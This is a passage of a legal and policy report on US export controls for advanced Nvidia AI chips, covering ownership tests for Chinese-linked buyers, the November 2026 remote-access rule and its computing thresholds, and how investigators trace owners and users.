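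The rule lasted six weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and the "legally distinct" standard returned. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* describes the suspension as an exchange in which China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths. Three Democratic senators, Wyden, Schumer and Warren, objected that the administration was bargaining with export controls and that the abrupt change would make it harder for companies to comply.

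The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed on 5 November, extended it to 10 January 2027. China announced two-month extensions of several of its own suspended measures on 9 November, after a video call between the two governments, according to *China extends pause on US tariffs* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The short extension suggests that both sides still see the rule as something to negotiate over, so a company planning a purchase for mid-January can't be sure which standard will apply.

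For chips, the headquarters test covers a subsidiary whose listed owner is a Chinese parent company, whether or not the Affiliates Rule is in force. The rule's suspension matters more for other goods that a data centre needs, such as network equipment, and for subsidiaries of listed companies from countries outside Group D:5.

### One company under both tests

Suppose a Malaysian data centre operator orders H200 servers. Its ownership is as follows:

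- A Singapore holding company owns 45%, and a shareholders' agreement lets it appoint four of the seven directors.
- A Malaysian pension fund owns another 45%.
- A lawyer in Penang owns the last 10%. Under a private agreement she is a nominee: she holds the shares for a Shenzhen company and votes as it tells her.
- The same Shenzhen company, which is on the Entity List, owns 60% of the Singapore holding company. Singaporean investors own the rest.

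The operator's shareholder list contains only Malaysian and Singaporean names, and nobody on it has a majority.

The obvious way to work out the Shenzhen company's stake is to multiply down the chain. It has 60% of 45%, which is 27%, plus the lawyer's 10%, for a total of 37%. This is a fair measure of its share of the profits, but it is the wrong sum for the Affiliates Rule. The rule also counts shares belonging to unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of who owns them. The Singapore company is 60% Shenzhen-owned, so it is restricted, and its whole 45% counts:

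45% + 10% = 55%

The operator is over the 50% threshold if BIS treats the lawyer's shares as belonging to the Shenzhen company. An investigator who never finds the private agreement will count only 45% and conclude that the rule doesn't apply.

The headquarters test does not require adding up shares. The Shenzhen company controls the Singapore company, which controls the operator's board, so there is a good case that the Shenzhen company is the ultimate parent even without the lawyer's shares. The table shows how the answers change with the facts, assuming that the managers work in Malaysia.

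| Facts | Affiliates Rule, when in force | Headquarters and ultimate parent test |
|---|---|---|
| As described above | Covered: 55% | Covered |
| The lawyer really owns her 10% | Not covered: 45% | Probably covered, because of the board seats |
| The lawyer really owns her 10%, and the Singapore company can't appoint most of the board | Not covered: 45% | Probably not covered |
| As described above, but the Shenzhen company isn't on any list | Not covered: no listed owner | Covered |
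| The Singapore company and the pension fund own 50% each and appoint equal numbers of directors | Covered: 50% | Unclear: depends on whether a company can have two ultimate parents |

Which column applies depends on the shipping date. If the seller shipped the servers on 15 October 2025, both tests applied, though the seller could contest the second using the arguments about BIS's non-enforcement policy. If it shipped them on 15 November 2026, only the headquarters test applied, because BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule.

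Minority stakes that carry some influence are probably the hardest cases. CBS News reported on 4 December 2026, in *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China*, that the Chinese government owns part of a company that Nvidia calls a core strategic partner in Southeast Asia. Part-ownership doesn't by itself make a company Chinese under the headquarters test. An investigator would want to know how large the stake is, which state company holds it and what rights come with it.

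### Finding the owner

Company registers are the usual starting point. In Singapore and Malaysia, anyone can pay a small fee for a company's profile, which lists its directors, shareholders and registered address. The investigator then looks up each corporate shareholder in its own country and repeats the process. The search can stop at a company in the British Virgin Islands, where the public register doesn't normally name shareholders. Registers record legal ownership, so in the example above the lawyer would appear as the owner of her 10%. A profile shows only current owners, but past filings show earlier owners and any former names. A company that has changed its name since its parent went on the Entity List deserves a closer look, although many companies change their names for ordinary reasons.

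The parent's accounts can be better evidence than the subsidiary's own records. A listed company has to publish accounts, and international accounting standards require it to include the companies it controls. If a Shenzhen company includes the Malaysian operator, it has told its auditors and investors that it controls the operator, and it will struggle to tell BIS otherwise. Failing to find the operator in published accounts doesn't rule out control, because a group may not name its smaller subsidiaries, an unlisted parent may publish nothing, and accounts can be a year out of date.

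When a newly formed company orders $100 million worth of servers, the investigator should find out who paid. Payments from China, or a loan that a Chinese company guaranteed, may expose an owner that the register doesn't show. But large customers often pay data centres in advance, and Chinese banks lend to companies they don't own, so the terms of the funding are more informative than its source. A lender that can replace the chief executive, for example, looks more like an owner than a lender entitled only to interest and repayment.

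An operator's people and addresses provide many leads but little proof of who its parent is. The operator may share directors, a telephone number or an email system with a Chinese group. Cotton (2025), a US senator, relayed press reports that Megaspeed had near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore while its executives were mostly in China. These facts bear directly on the headquarters half of the test because they suggest where managers make decisions. A shared address is weaker evidence, since firms that set up companies for clients often register hundreds at one office. Nationality is weaker still, because a Singaporean can run a company for a parent in Beijing and a Chinese engineer in Penang can own an independent business.

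None of these sources directly shows who controls the buyer, which is the legal question, because most of them record something else. Internal documents such as board minutes, budget approvals and bank mandates get closer because they show who can refuse a large purchase, and BIS can sometimes get them with a subpoena. If the Malaysian managers need permission from Shenzhen even for a routine purchase such as a forklift, it hardly matters who the registered shareholders are.

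The seller's own file on the buyer is also worth having. Rosenbaum and Levitt advise sellers to research customers' corporate structure thoroughly, and Crowell & Moring recommend tracing "ultimate beneficial ownership". That phrase normally refers to the people behind a company, so a seller who follows the advice literally may identify a Singaporean billionaire and overlook the Shenzhen company through which he holds his shares. Under strict liability, a careful search doesn't excuse an unlicensed sale, but it makes wilfulness very hard to prove, whereas a file with an unanswered question about the parent makes wilfulness easier to prove.

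### Chinese-owned companies in the United States

Neither ownership test applies inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the headquarters test applies to "all destinations outside the United States", and the Affiliates Rule covered only non-US companies. If Nvidia sells a server to a Chinese company's subsidiary in California and the server stays there, the sale is not an export.

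*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026), an investigation published on 25 November, identified two such buyers. Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings. The first buyer is RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later became a preferred partner. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky, in a deal worth $120 million, or $400,000 per server.

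CBS also found that Yuxing's chief executive has a degree from a Chinese military college. The degree may be relevant to investigating military use of the chips, but it has no bearing on who owns RiCloud. The listing is much more useful because it requires Yuxing to publish accounts.

The second company, Aivres, used to share the Inspur name with its Chinese parent. BIS put Inspur on the Entity List in March 2023 but didn't list Aivres, which Nvidia ranks in the top tier of its partners. The Affiliates Rule wouldn't have covered Aivres even without the suspension, because Aivres is a US company.

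Aivres also sent at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a New York Times analysis of trade records cited by CBS. Computers with Blackwell chips made up about $3 billion of that. Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) describes the goods as going on to China, while Asia Times reports that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Servers can do that from Malaysia without entering China. Whether this is a smuggling case depends on whether they crossed the Chinese border, which records of shipments to Southeast Asia can't show.

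AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government hasn't accused either company of wrongdoing. An Nvidia spokesman told the New York Times that the company doesn't support diversion and sells only to well-known partners that work with it to follow the export rules.

If a Chinese-owned company in California sends its servers abroad, an investigator has to apply the rules to that shipment separately:

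- If it ships them to its own data centre in Malaysia, the recipient has a Chinese ultimate parent and the shipment needs a licence.
- If it sells them to an independent Malaysian company, the headquarters test looks only at the recipient, and the exporter's Chinese owner doesn't matter. Whether the sale needs a licence then depends on the rules for Malaysia on that date.
- If it keeps the servers in California and rents them to customers in China, it hasn't exported the hardware, and the case turns on the rules about remote use.

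TweakTown's *Loophole* relayed an earlier report of the last possibility, in which ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from the software company Oracle.

A seller who would ask a Malaysian customer for its ownership chart may not ask a Californian one, because the domestic sale doesn't require it. If the servers are then moved to Malaysia, the paperwork may show a US exporter and a local buyer, with no sign of the Chinese company in between. There is still a case for leaving domestic sales alone, since US authorities can easily search servers in San Jose with a warrant and BIS can control their export, but this protection depends on somebody noticing the move.

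Ownership checks can fail even when a buyer applies for a licence. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal opened an inquiry into licences for H200 sales to China in a letter dated 12 November 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They wrote that the Commerce Department had approved buyers with ties to the Chinese government and military, including "cutout" companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Both are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, and they relied partly on press reports. But confirming that a company is present at its listed address is one of the easier ownership checks, and the licensing system lets BIS do it before the chips leave.

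## Working out who uses the computing power

A Chinese customer can use all the computing power of a data centre that has no Chinese owner. Until November 2026, BIS could seldom do much about this, because renting a chip isn't the same as exporting it. Such rentals can now matter a great deal, depending on who the customer is, how much computing power it can use and when the service began.

### Why renting a chip wasn't an export

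In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion (a formal answer to a company's question about the rules) on "grid" and cloud computing. The opinion concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The EAR control goods, software and technology. A customer who rents a computer sends in data and gets results back. The provider doesn't ship the computer or have to give the customer any software or technical know-how, so BIS reasoned that there is nothing for an export licence to cover. BIS also reasoned that the provider isn't the exporter of what the customer produces. If an engineer in Shanghai uses a rented machine to design a controlled part and downloads the design, the customer is responsible for any export,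 because the customer benefits from it.

BIS treated software much the same way. Wiley explain that a company could host controlled software on a US server and let people abroad use it, as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

The 2009 opinion covered the rental, but not the delivery of the server to the data centre. It also left in place separate rules that forbid Americans from knowingly helping with certain weapons programmes, whether or not they export anything.

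The position suits AI badly, though it was reasonable enough when the main worry was that someone would put a powerful computer in a weapons laboratory. A company training a model mostly wants the finished weights, which it can download. If it trains the model on rented chips in Malaysia, it can then run the model in China on whatever hardware it has there.

"Renting" also covers several different arrangements:

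- In *colocation*, the customer owns the servers and the data centre provides space, power and cooling. A Chinese customer is then the buyer of the chips, so the headquarters test applies to the purchase and the 2009 opinion is no help.
- In a *dedicated lease*, the operator owns the servers but one customer has sole use of them, often for years. The operator may have bought them to that customer's specification.
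- In *on-demand* service, customers share a pool of machines and pay by the hour.

On-demand service fits the 2009 opinion best. A dedicated lease fits it less well because the customer has almost everything an owner has. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" the item. A company in Shanghai with a five-year lease on 1,000 chips in Malaysia uses them, but it is hard to say that it has received them.

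### Steps towards control

BIS knew for years before it acted that Chinese companies were using rented computing power. In its October 2023 chip rule, it asked the public how it might respond. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a red flag for cloud providers, but Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) lists this under the guidance on model weights, so it wasn't a general control on renting out chips.

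On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also issued a policy statement on training AI models. The statement warned that existing rules on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence could apply to companies that train models for customers headquartered in China or elsewhere in Country Group D:5. A licence might be necessary in three situations:

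- A seller ships chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train such a model.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips changes their use or user, knowing that they will be used to train one.
- An American provides support or services, knowing that they will help with the training.

In each case the company also has to know that the model is for a weapons or military intelligence purpose, or for a military intelligence user. This is hard to prove, because someone who rents 2,000 chips to a Chinese chatbot company usually doesn't know what the company's other customers do, and a general-purpose model can serve a shopping site and an intelligence agency equally well. The statement did put cloud providers on notice that cloud rental can be an export control matter. A provider with an email showing that its customer worked for a military intelligence unit could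 no longer plausibly say it had never considered this.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for H200 sales to China in January. A Chinese data centre with licensed H200s could rent them to a company that BIS would never have approved as a buyer, so the rule requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. Applicants must also give BIS lists of certain remote users.

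Investigators can use these lists mainly by comparing them with the data centre's bills. If the data centre charged a customer that should have been listed but wasn't, there may be a case for misrepresentation, or for failing to correct a statement that was true when the company made it. But the requirement applies only to those who apply for a licence under that policy, so a Malaysian operator that bought its H200s in 2025 without needing a licence never had to list anyone.

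### What section 744.24 covers

The remote access rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. This section requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer covered chips if the sender knows that the chips are for a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case.

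The control applies to both tiers of processor chips and to computers containing them, but not to high-bandwidth memory on its own. Normally a foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled US content falls outside the EAR, but Morrison Foerster note that companies can't rely on this exception here. If a manufacturer builds a covered US chip into its own server, the server is therefore controlled even if most of its content is Taiwanese.

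The section applies to data centres "wherever located", but it still requires an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which by definition happens in a foreign country. A server that has never left the United States has been through none of these. On a plain reading, a US data centre can therefore keep renting chips to a Chinese company, as Oracle reportedly did to ByteDance, unless the weapons and military intelligence rules apply.

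#### Knowledge

Section 744.24 requires the sender to have knowledge at the time of the transaction, which makes it more lenient than the rule on direct sales to Chinese-owned companies, at least where that rule imposes strict liability. A seller that checks properly but is deceived about the buyer's customers probably hasn't violated section 744.24, whereas one deceived about the buyer's owner may still have violated the direct-sales rule.

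The Bureau of Industry and Security says that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on direct or indirect ownership. For a data-centre operator, this means tracing each large customer to its ultimate parent. A server maker has a harder job, because it must ask about the operator's customers, whom it may never deal with. An operator that refuses to name its customers may be protecting a trade secret, but a seller takes a considerable risk if it ships anyway after learning that the operator's sales staff spend most of their time in Shenzhen.

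#### Direct and indirect access

The section covers "direct or indirect access", so it still applies when a Chinese customer goes through a reseller in Singapore. The word "for" may widen it further. A Singaporean company might, for example, train a model under contract for a company in Beijing whose staff never log in to the machines. Only the Singaporean company has an account, but it is using the computing power for the Beijing company.

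The limits of this are uncertain. When someone in Shanghai pays a monthly fee for a chatbot running in Japan, each question uses a little of a chip's time. In a loose sense this is indirect access to computing power, and millions of such users might together use more than the threshold. But these users can only ask questions, not train a model of their own. BIS's stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, which favours leaving chatbot users out. A company that sends a chatbot millions of questions to collect training data for its own model would be a harder case.

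#### The threshold

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The number of chips needed to pass this threshold depends on the type of chip. In the table, each chip's TPP is its speed as published by Nvidia, without sparsity, multiplied by bit length.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above 12 million | Eight-chip servers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
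| H100 or H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 334 | 42 |

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer with 757 chips has 11,984,824 TPP and is below the 12,000,000 threshold. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656. Because these chips usually come in servers of eight, the practical limit is 94 servers, or 752 chips.

A cluster of 757 H100s is small by the standards of a leading AI company, but it isn't trivial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections and the same TPP. The same run would take about 3,700 hours, or five months, on 757 H100s.

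TPP measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A customer that rents 400 H100s for a year gets the same number of chip-hours as one that rents 800 for six months, but only the second is over the threshold. The distinction makes some sense because a larger cluster can finish a training run sooner, but a customer willing to wait can still do a lot of computing below the limit.

On-demand service is harder to measure. If a contract guarantees a customer 500 H100s and lets it use another 500 when they are available, the figure could be 500, 1,000 or whatever the customer used last month. The section is about providing access, which suggests that what the customer is entitled to use matters more than its average use. An investigator should get the contract as well as the bills, because the bills may show only what the customer used.

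It is also unclear whether unrelated Chinese customers count together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to "companies". If two unconnected Chinese companies rent 500 H100s each, each is below the threshold alone, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. The word "aggregate" and the control's focus on the data centre support adding them up. A cautious operator would do so, though one accused of a violation would presumably argue against it.

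#### Linked data centres

Morrison Foerster explain that the threshold also applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Digital links are enough, so an operator can't avoid the threshold just by dividing a cluster between two buildings, even if they are far apart.

Nearly all data centres are connected to the internet, so BIS can't mean an ordinary connection. The important evidence is how the sites operate. Two sites are probably linked if one program sends jobs to whichever has free chips and both keep copies of the same data, but probably not if the customer has to log in to each separately and move its own files. The answer is less clear when the operator keeps the sites separate but the customer uses its own software to train one model across both, which the operator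 may not know about.

Knowing who owns two sites is not enough to tell whether they are linked. A Chinese customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. On a plain reading of the section, none of the operators would need a licence, even though the customer would be renting 3,500 chips. Someone would have to investigate the customer to find this, because no operator's records would show the total.

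#### Later changes of use

An operator that already has the chips needs a licence if it switches from an acceptable use to giving a Chinese customer access above the threshold. Morrison Foerster point out that this applies whether or not the operator was a party to the original sale. The same rule therefore covers a company that bought second-hand servers from a bankrupt competitor and one that ordered them from the manufacturer.

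An operator may need a licence even if it installs no new equipment. If a customer with 700 H100s asks for another 80 from the operator's spare stock, it will have 780 and the operator will need a licence. A takeover can have the same effect even if the customer orders nothing more. If a Chinese company buys the parent of a Singaporean customer that already rents 1,000 H100s, the customer now has a Chinese ultimate parent, and the operator may be over the threshold because of a deal it had no part in. It is debatable whether this counts as a change in the chips' end use or end user, but an operator that knows about the takeover would be unwise to ignore it.

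#### Commercial recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social media app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these don't pose the same threat to national security. Large Chinese internet companies use many chips for this work, so the exemption is valuable to them and to the data centres that serve them.

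The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, so being a social media company isn't enough to qualify. ByteDance recommends videos on TikTok and also develops large language models. If it rented 2,000 H100s and used them only for recommendations, the exemption would apply, but it could start training a language model on the same chips the next day without any change to the hardware.

An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see what its customer runs, and may have promised not to look. The pattern of chip activity can offer some clues. Systems that serve recommendations respond to users, so their activity tends to rise and fall with the time of day, while a large training run keeps hundreds of chips busy and in constant communication for weeks. But recommender systems need training too, and some now use designs borrowed from language models. Activity patterns can give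 reason to question what a customer says it is doing, but the customer's job records are much better evidence of what it was training.

When a customer uses only some of its chips for an exempt purpose, it is unclear whether those chips count towards the threshold. If ByteDance used 1,500 of the 2,000 chips for recommendations and 500 for a language model, the 500 would have a TPP of 7.9 million. If only those 500 count, the total is below the threshold and the operator needs no licence. If the exempt chips count too, the total is 31.7 million. Excluding the exempt chips seems more consistent with the reason for the exemption.

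#### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese customers before BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule gives this period to existing data centre services, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. Shipments already on their way have a separate, conditional 30-day allowance, according to Morrison Foerster.

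The start date of the service is therefore worth checking. An operator that began serving a Chinese customer on 25 November can't use the 90 days, and might backdate the contract to 10 November. The customer's first payment and the record of its first login are harder to alter than the date on the contract.

A service that was below the threshold on 19 November also falls outside the provision, because it wasn't yet "significant". The operator needs a licence before expanding it past 12 million TPP in December.

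Operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is odd because BIS would normally warn of a penalty for acting without a required licence. BIS may be unsure whether continuing an existing service involves any export or transfer that it could penalise. For an operator that replaces its chips every few years, losing access to new ones could be worse than a fine.

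### A borderline case

Suppose a Japanese company has data centres in Osaka and Nagoya. It owns H100 servers that it bought lawfully in 2025, and Japan isn't one of the five countries for which the November rule added a general licence requirement. On 20 November 2026 it leases 100 of the servers to a reseller in Singapore, 52 in Osaka and 48 in Nagoya. The reseller has three customers:

- A Shanghai AI company takes 50 servers in Osaka and 44 in Nagoya from 24 November.
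- The Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore takes the other two in Osaka from 1 December.
- A university in Thailand takes the remaining four in Nagoya.

Each server has a TPP of 126,656. The Shanghai company's 94 servers total 11,905,664, just below the threshold. Someone at the reseller probably chose the number of servers to stay under it.

The subsidiary has a Chinese ultimate parent, so its two servers should count too. That makes 96:

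96 × 126,656 = 12,158,976

The total, which excludes the university's servers, passes the threshold on 1 December only if the Osaka and Nagoya sites are linked. The Chinese companies have 6,586,112 TPP in Osaka and 5,572,864 TPP in Nagoya.

If the reseller runs one system for assigning jobs, and copies the Shanghai company's data between the sites every night so that training can continue if one of them fails, the sites seem to form a single system. The Japanese company may object that it sold the reseller two separate batches of servers and never connected them. That probably doesn't matter, because the question is how the sites work together, not which company installed the software.

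The next question is who needed the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security places the duty on the data centre's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer". The reseller is the easiest target because it knew all three customers and could work out the total. The Japanese company's position depends on what it knew. If the reseller described its customers as "regional research groups" and nothing suggested otherwise, the company has a good defence. If the company's engineers had been answering support requests from the Shanghai company's staff since November, it would struggle to deny that it was aware of a high probability.

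Suppose the reseller notices the problem on 30 November and puts the subsidiary's two servers in an unconnected data centre in Seoul. The linked sites stay at 94 servers, and no licence seems necessary. This looks like lawful avoidance if the separation is real and nobody lied about it, though an investigator may suspect evasion. That would change if the reseller moved the servers only on paper and left them running in Osaka.

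### Were earlier rentals legal?

For a rental that ended before 19 November 2026, the usual answer has been that no licence was needed unless the weapons or military intelligence rules applied. Wiley says that before the rule, US export controls didn't stop data centres from providing remote access to places that the equipment couldn't be exported to without a licence.

BIS seems less sure that all of it was legal. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the status of earlier data centre projects in which Chinese companies had remote access. BIS says the old law already required a licence to export chips "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. The 2023 headquarters test covered chips sent *to* such companies, and "for" could be broader. If a Malaysian operator ordered 1,000 H100s in 2024 to fulfil a contract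 with one customer in Shanghai, it arguably bought them for that customer.

On this view, the violation was the delivery of the chips. The 2009 opinion doesn't settle the matter, because it was about the service. A seller that knew about the contract could be liable for shipping without a licence. The operator could then be liable for using chips that it knew had been delivered in violation of the rules.

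There are good reasons to contest this. The Malaysian operator received the chips, paid for them and kept them, so it was the natural end user under the EAR's own definition. BIS had published its position on cloud computing, and companies had relied on it for more than a decade. When BIS asked in 2023 how it should deal with rented computing, it suggested that the existing rules didn't cover it. The 90 days to apply for permission are also hard to reconcile with the idea that these services were unlawful all along, since agencies don't usually offer such a period for conduct that is already illegal.

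Supporters of the rule have also talked as if the old law allowed rental. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years". A loophole is normally something the law permits, though a politician's choice of words isn't legal authority.

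BIS's argument is much stronger for some dedicated leases than for cloud computing in general. Suppose the Shanghai customer chose the chips, paid for them in advance, had sole use for their whole working life and could buy them for a dollar at the end. The operator would then be providing little more than a building and electricity, and a court might well decide that the customer was the real buyer, which would bring the case under the ordinary headquarters test. But if the operator bought a general stock of chips and a Chinese company later rented some by the hour, it is hard to see what the seller did wrong.

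An investigator looking into an old rental should therefore look for the purchase order and any contract that preceded it. Even if these show that the operator bought the chips for one Chinese customer, a criminal case would be hard to win, because the defendant could cite BIS's own opinion as its reason for thinking the arrangement was legal.

### Does BIS have the power to regulate cloud services?

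BIS controlled the movement or transfer of chips, and made the need for a licence depend on who would use them. It did not require a licence to sell computing time. The distinction matters because the Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and logging in to a computer isn't obviously any of these.

BIS has fairly clear authority to restrict new shipments based on how the chips will be used. It has long made licences depend on what the recipient will do with an item. If it can refuse to license a machine tool for a factory that will make missile parts, it can probably refuse to license chips for a data centre that will serve a Chinese AI company.

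BIS's authority is more doubtful when the chips are already abroad and the operator signs up a new customer. BIS can argue that this is an in-country transfer because the end use or end user has changed. The operator can reply that it is still renting out computing power and only the customer has changed. If BIS wins that argument, it can control a foreign company's choice of customers for as long as the chips last. The policy may require that control, but a court might want Congress to authorize it more clearly.

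BIS's position is weakest where a service began before the rule and has continued unchanged, because nothing has moved and the user and the use are the same. BIS could argue that each renewal or expansion of the contract is a new transfer, but that wouldn't cover an unaltered five-year lease from 2025.

The rule also has an unusual origin. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had ordered and written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A challenger might argue that the Commerce Department didn't exercise its own judgement. This objection seems weaker than the one about the Act, since Commerce did issue the rule and other departments regularly take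 part in export control decisions.

The courts are unlikely to settle the question quickly, because the Act exempts BIS from the law under which companies usually challenge federal regulations. The question is more likely to reach a court when BIS tries to penalise someone, or if a company argues that BIS went entirely beyond its powers. The outcome is harder to predict since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, after which judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

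Congress could settle most of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access under the 2018 Act, as it already can exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in 2024, but the Senate did not. The House passed the current version by a large majority in January 2026, and it will lapse unless the Senate also passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

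Opponents of BIS's broad reading can cite the bill as evidence that the agency lacks the power, since Congress wouldn't need to grant BIS a power it already had. Courts usually give this kind of argument little weight, because legislators also write bills to remove doubt, and one house's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Besides confirming the November rule, the bill would let BIS control the access itself without first finding an export or transfer, so BIS could also write rules for Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

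## Finding leads and obtaining records

Outsiders have little reason to look at a data centre that rents chips to an undisclosed Chinese customer. No cargo is missing, and the seller, the operator and the customer may all be happy with the deal, so nobody complains. Investigators therefore depend heavily on information that other people collected for other purposes.

### Where cases begin

BIS can start by searching export declarations for servers shipped from the United States to Malaysia. The declarations list the sender, the intended recipient and the declared value. Servers built in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia do not appear in US declarations, so analysts look for them in foreign customs records, some of which commercial firms collect and sell.

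C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, used such records to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In about six months of Chinese government records, it also found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, which suppliers had bundled into multimillion-dollar contracts. C4ADS warns that these figures almost certainly understate the real volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The gap could be very large, since in the Super Micro case alone, prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks.

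Trade data also cover chips only until they reach the data centre. Megaspeed's reported $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports, for instance, show how much the company bought but not who used it.

Nvidia and the server makers know more about individual machines. Their records link each serial number to its first buyer, and a later repair request can show where the machine has gone. In a smuggling case, a repair request from Shenzhen for a server sold to Malaysia is an excellent lead. If the server stayed in Malaysia, the request will normally come from its operator, so it usually won't identify the operator's customer. Nvidia may not know who the operator is, because it sells many chips through server makers and distributors.

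Licence applications name the buyer and the user before anything ships, and applications to sell H200s to China need more detail than most. According to the law firm Fenwick, they must list any cloud provider's intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The applicant must also verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on the chips to users unknown to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that applications must cover the chips' physical security. Since November 2026, BIS has also received applications for sales to Malaysia and the other four high-risk countries, and reports on exempt sales to American companies there.

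All of this information comes from companies that chose to apply, and a company with something to hide may not apply. Sometimes the best lead is a mismatch, such as a buyer that BIS turned down in March reappearing in June as another company's customer.

Insiders are probably the best source on rented computing. An engineer at the data centre may know that a supposedly Singaporean customer takes its instructions from Hangzhou, which no customs record will show. But the engineer may have just been fired and hold a grudge, and a rival operator that sends in a tip has a commercial interest in doing so. A tip that comes with a contract is much more useful than one without, though investigators still have to check that the contract is genuine.

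Some companies report themselves, usually because BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. A good disclosure includes internal emails and a list of shipments that BIS might have needed months to put together. However, it can cover only what the company discovered, and the company's lawyers decide how far to look and may prefer to find that one salesman was responsible.

Intelligence agencies can sometimes supply missing information. Analysts can roughly estimate how much computing a site can hold from a satellite photograph of its cooling equipment, but the photograph doesn't show who the computing is for. An intercepted message may identify the customer, but using it in court could expose how the agency got it. The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, which contains the 2018 Act's enforcement powers, requires officials to share relevant information only to the extent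 consistent with protecting intelligence sources and methods. Investigators may therefore have to establish the same fact from another source, such as a bank record or a former employee.

Press and research reports can prompt BIS to act even when they contain little that a prosecutor could use. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), BIS posted its May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries after an unsigned paper about the loophole had circulated in Washington. Its author wrote that "the floodgates have quietly opened", but it was unclear how many chips had gone through the loophole.

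### The August 2026 review

Most leads point to a company, but in August 2026 BIS's enforcement staff began sorting countries into two lists, one for chip smuggling into China and one for remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

A run of strong Chinese AI models prompted the review, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), which drew on a Bloomberg story. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores came close to those of the newest American systems. A White House official then accused Moonshot of using illegally obtained chips. The official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department, and BIS's enforcement staff started their review a few days later.

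The first list was ordinary enforcement work, but the second was unusual because enforcement staff normally look for violations, and renting chips abroad was generally legal. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican supporter of the remote access bill, said BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access, according to Asia Times. The Commerce Department had also shelved its own draft rules, including one that would have restricted sales to Malaysia and Thailand over fears of diversion.

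It still made sense to draw up the second list. A lawful rental can depend on unlawfully obtained chips, and officials considering a new rule would want to know where it would matter. When BIS issued the remote access rule three months later, the list became a guide to where violations might occur, though only a rough one, since a country may be on it because of two data centres out of fifty.

### Getting records in the United States

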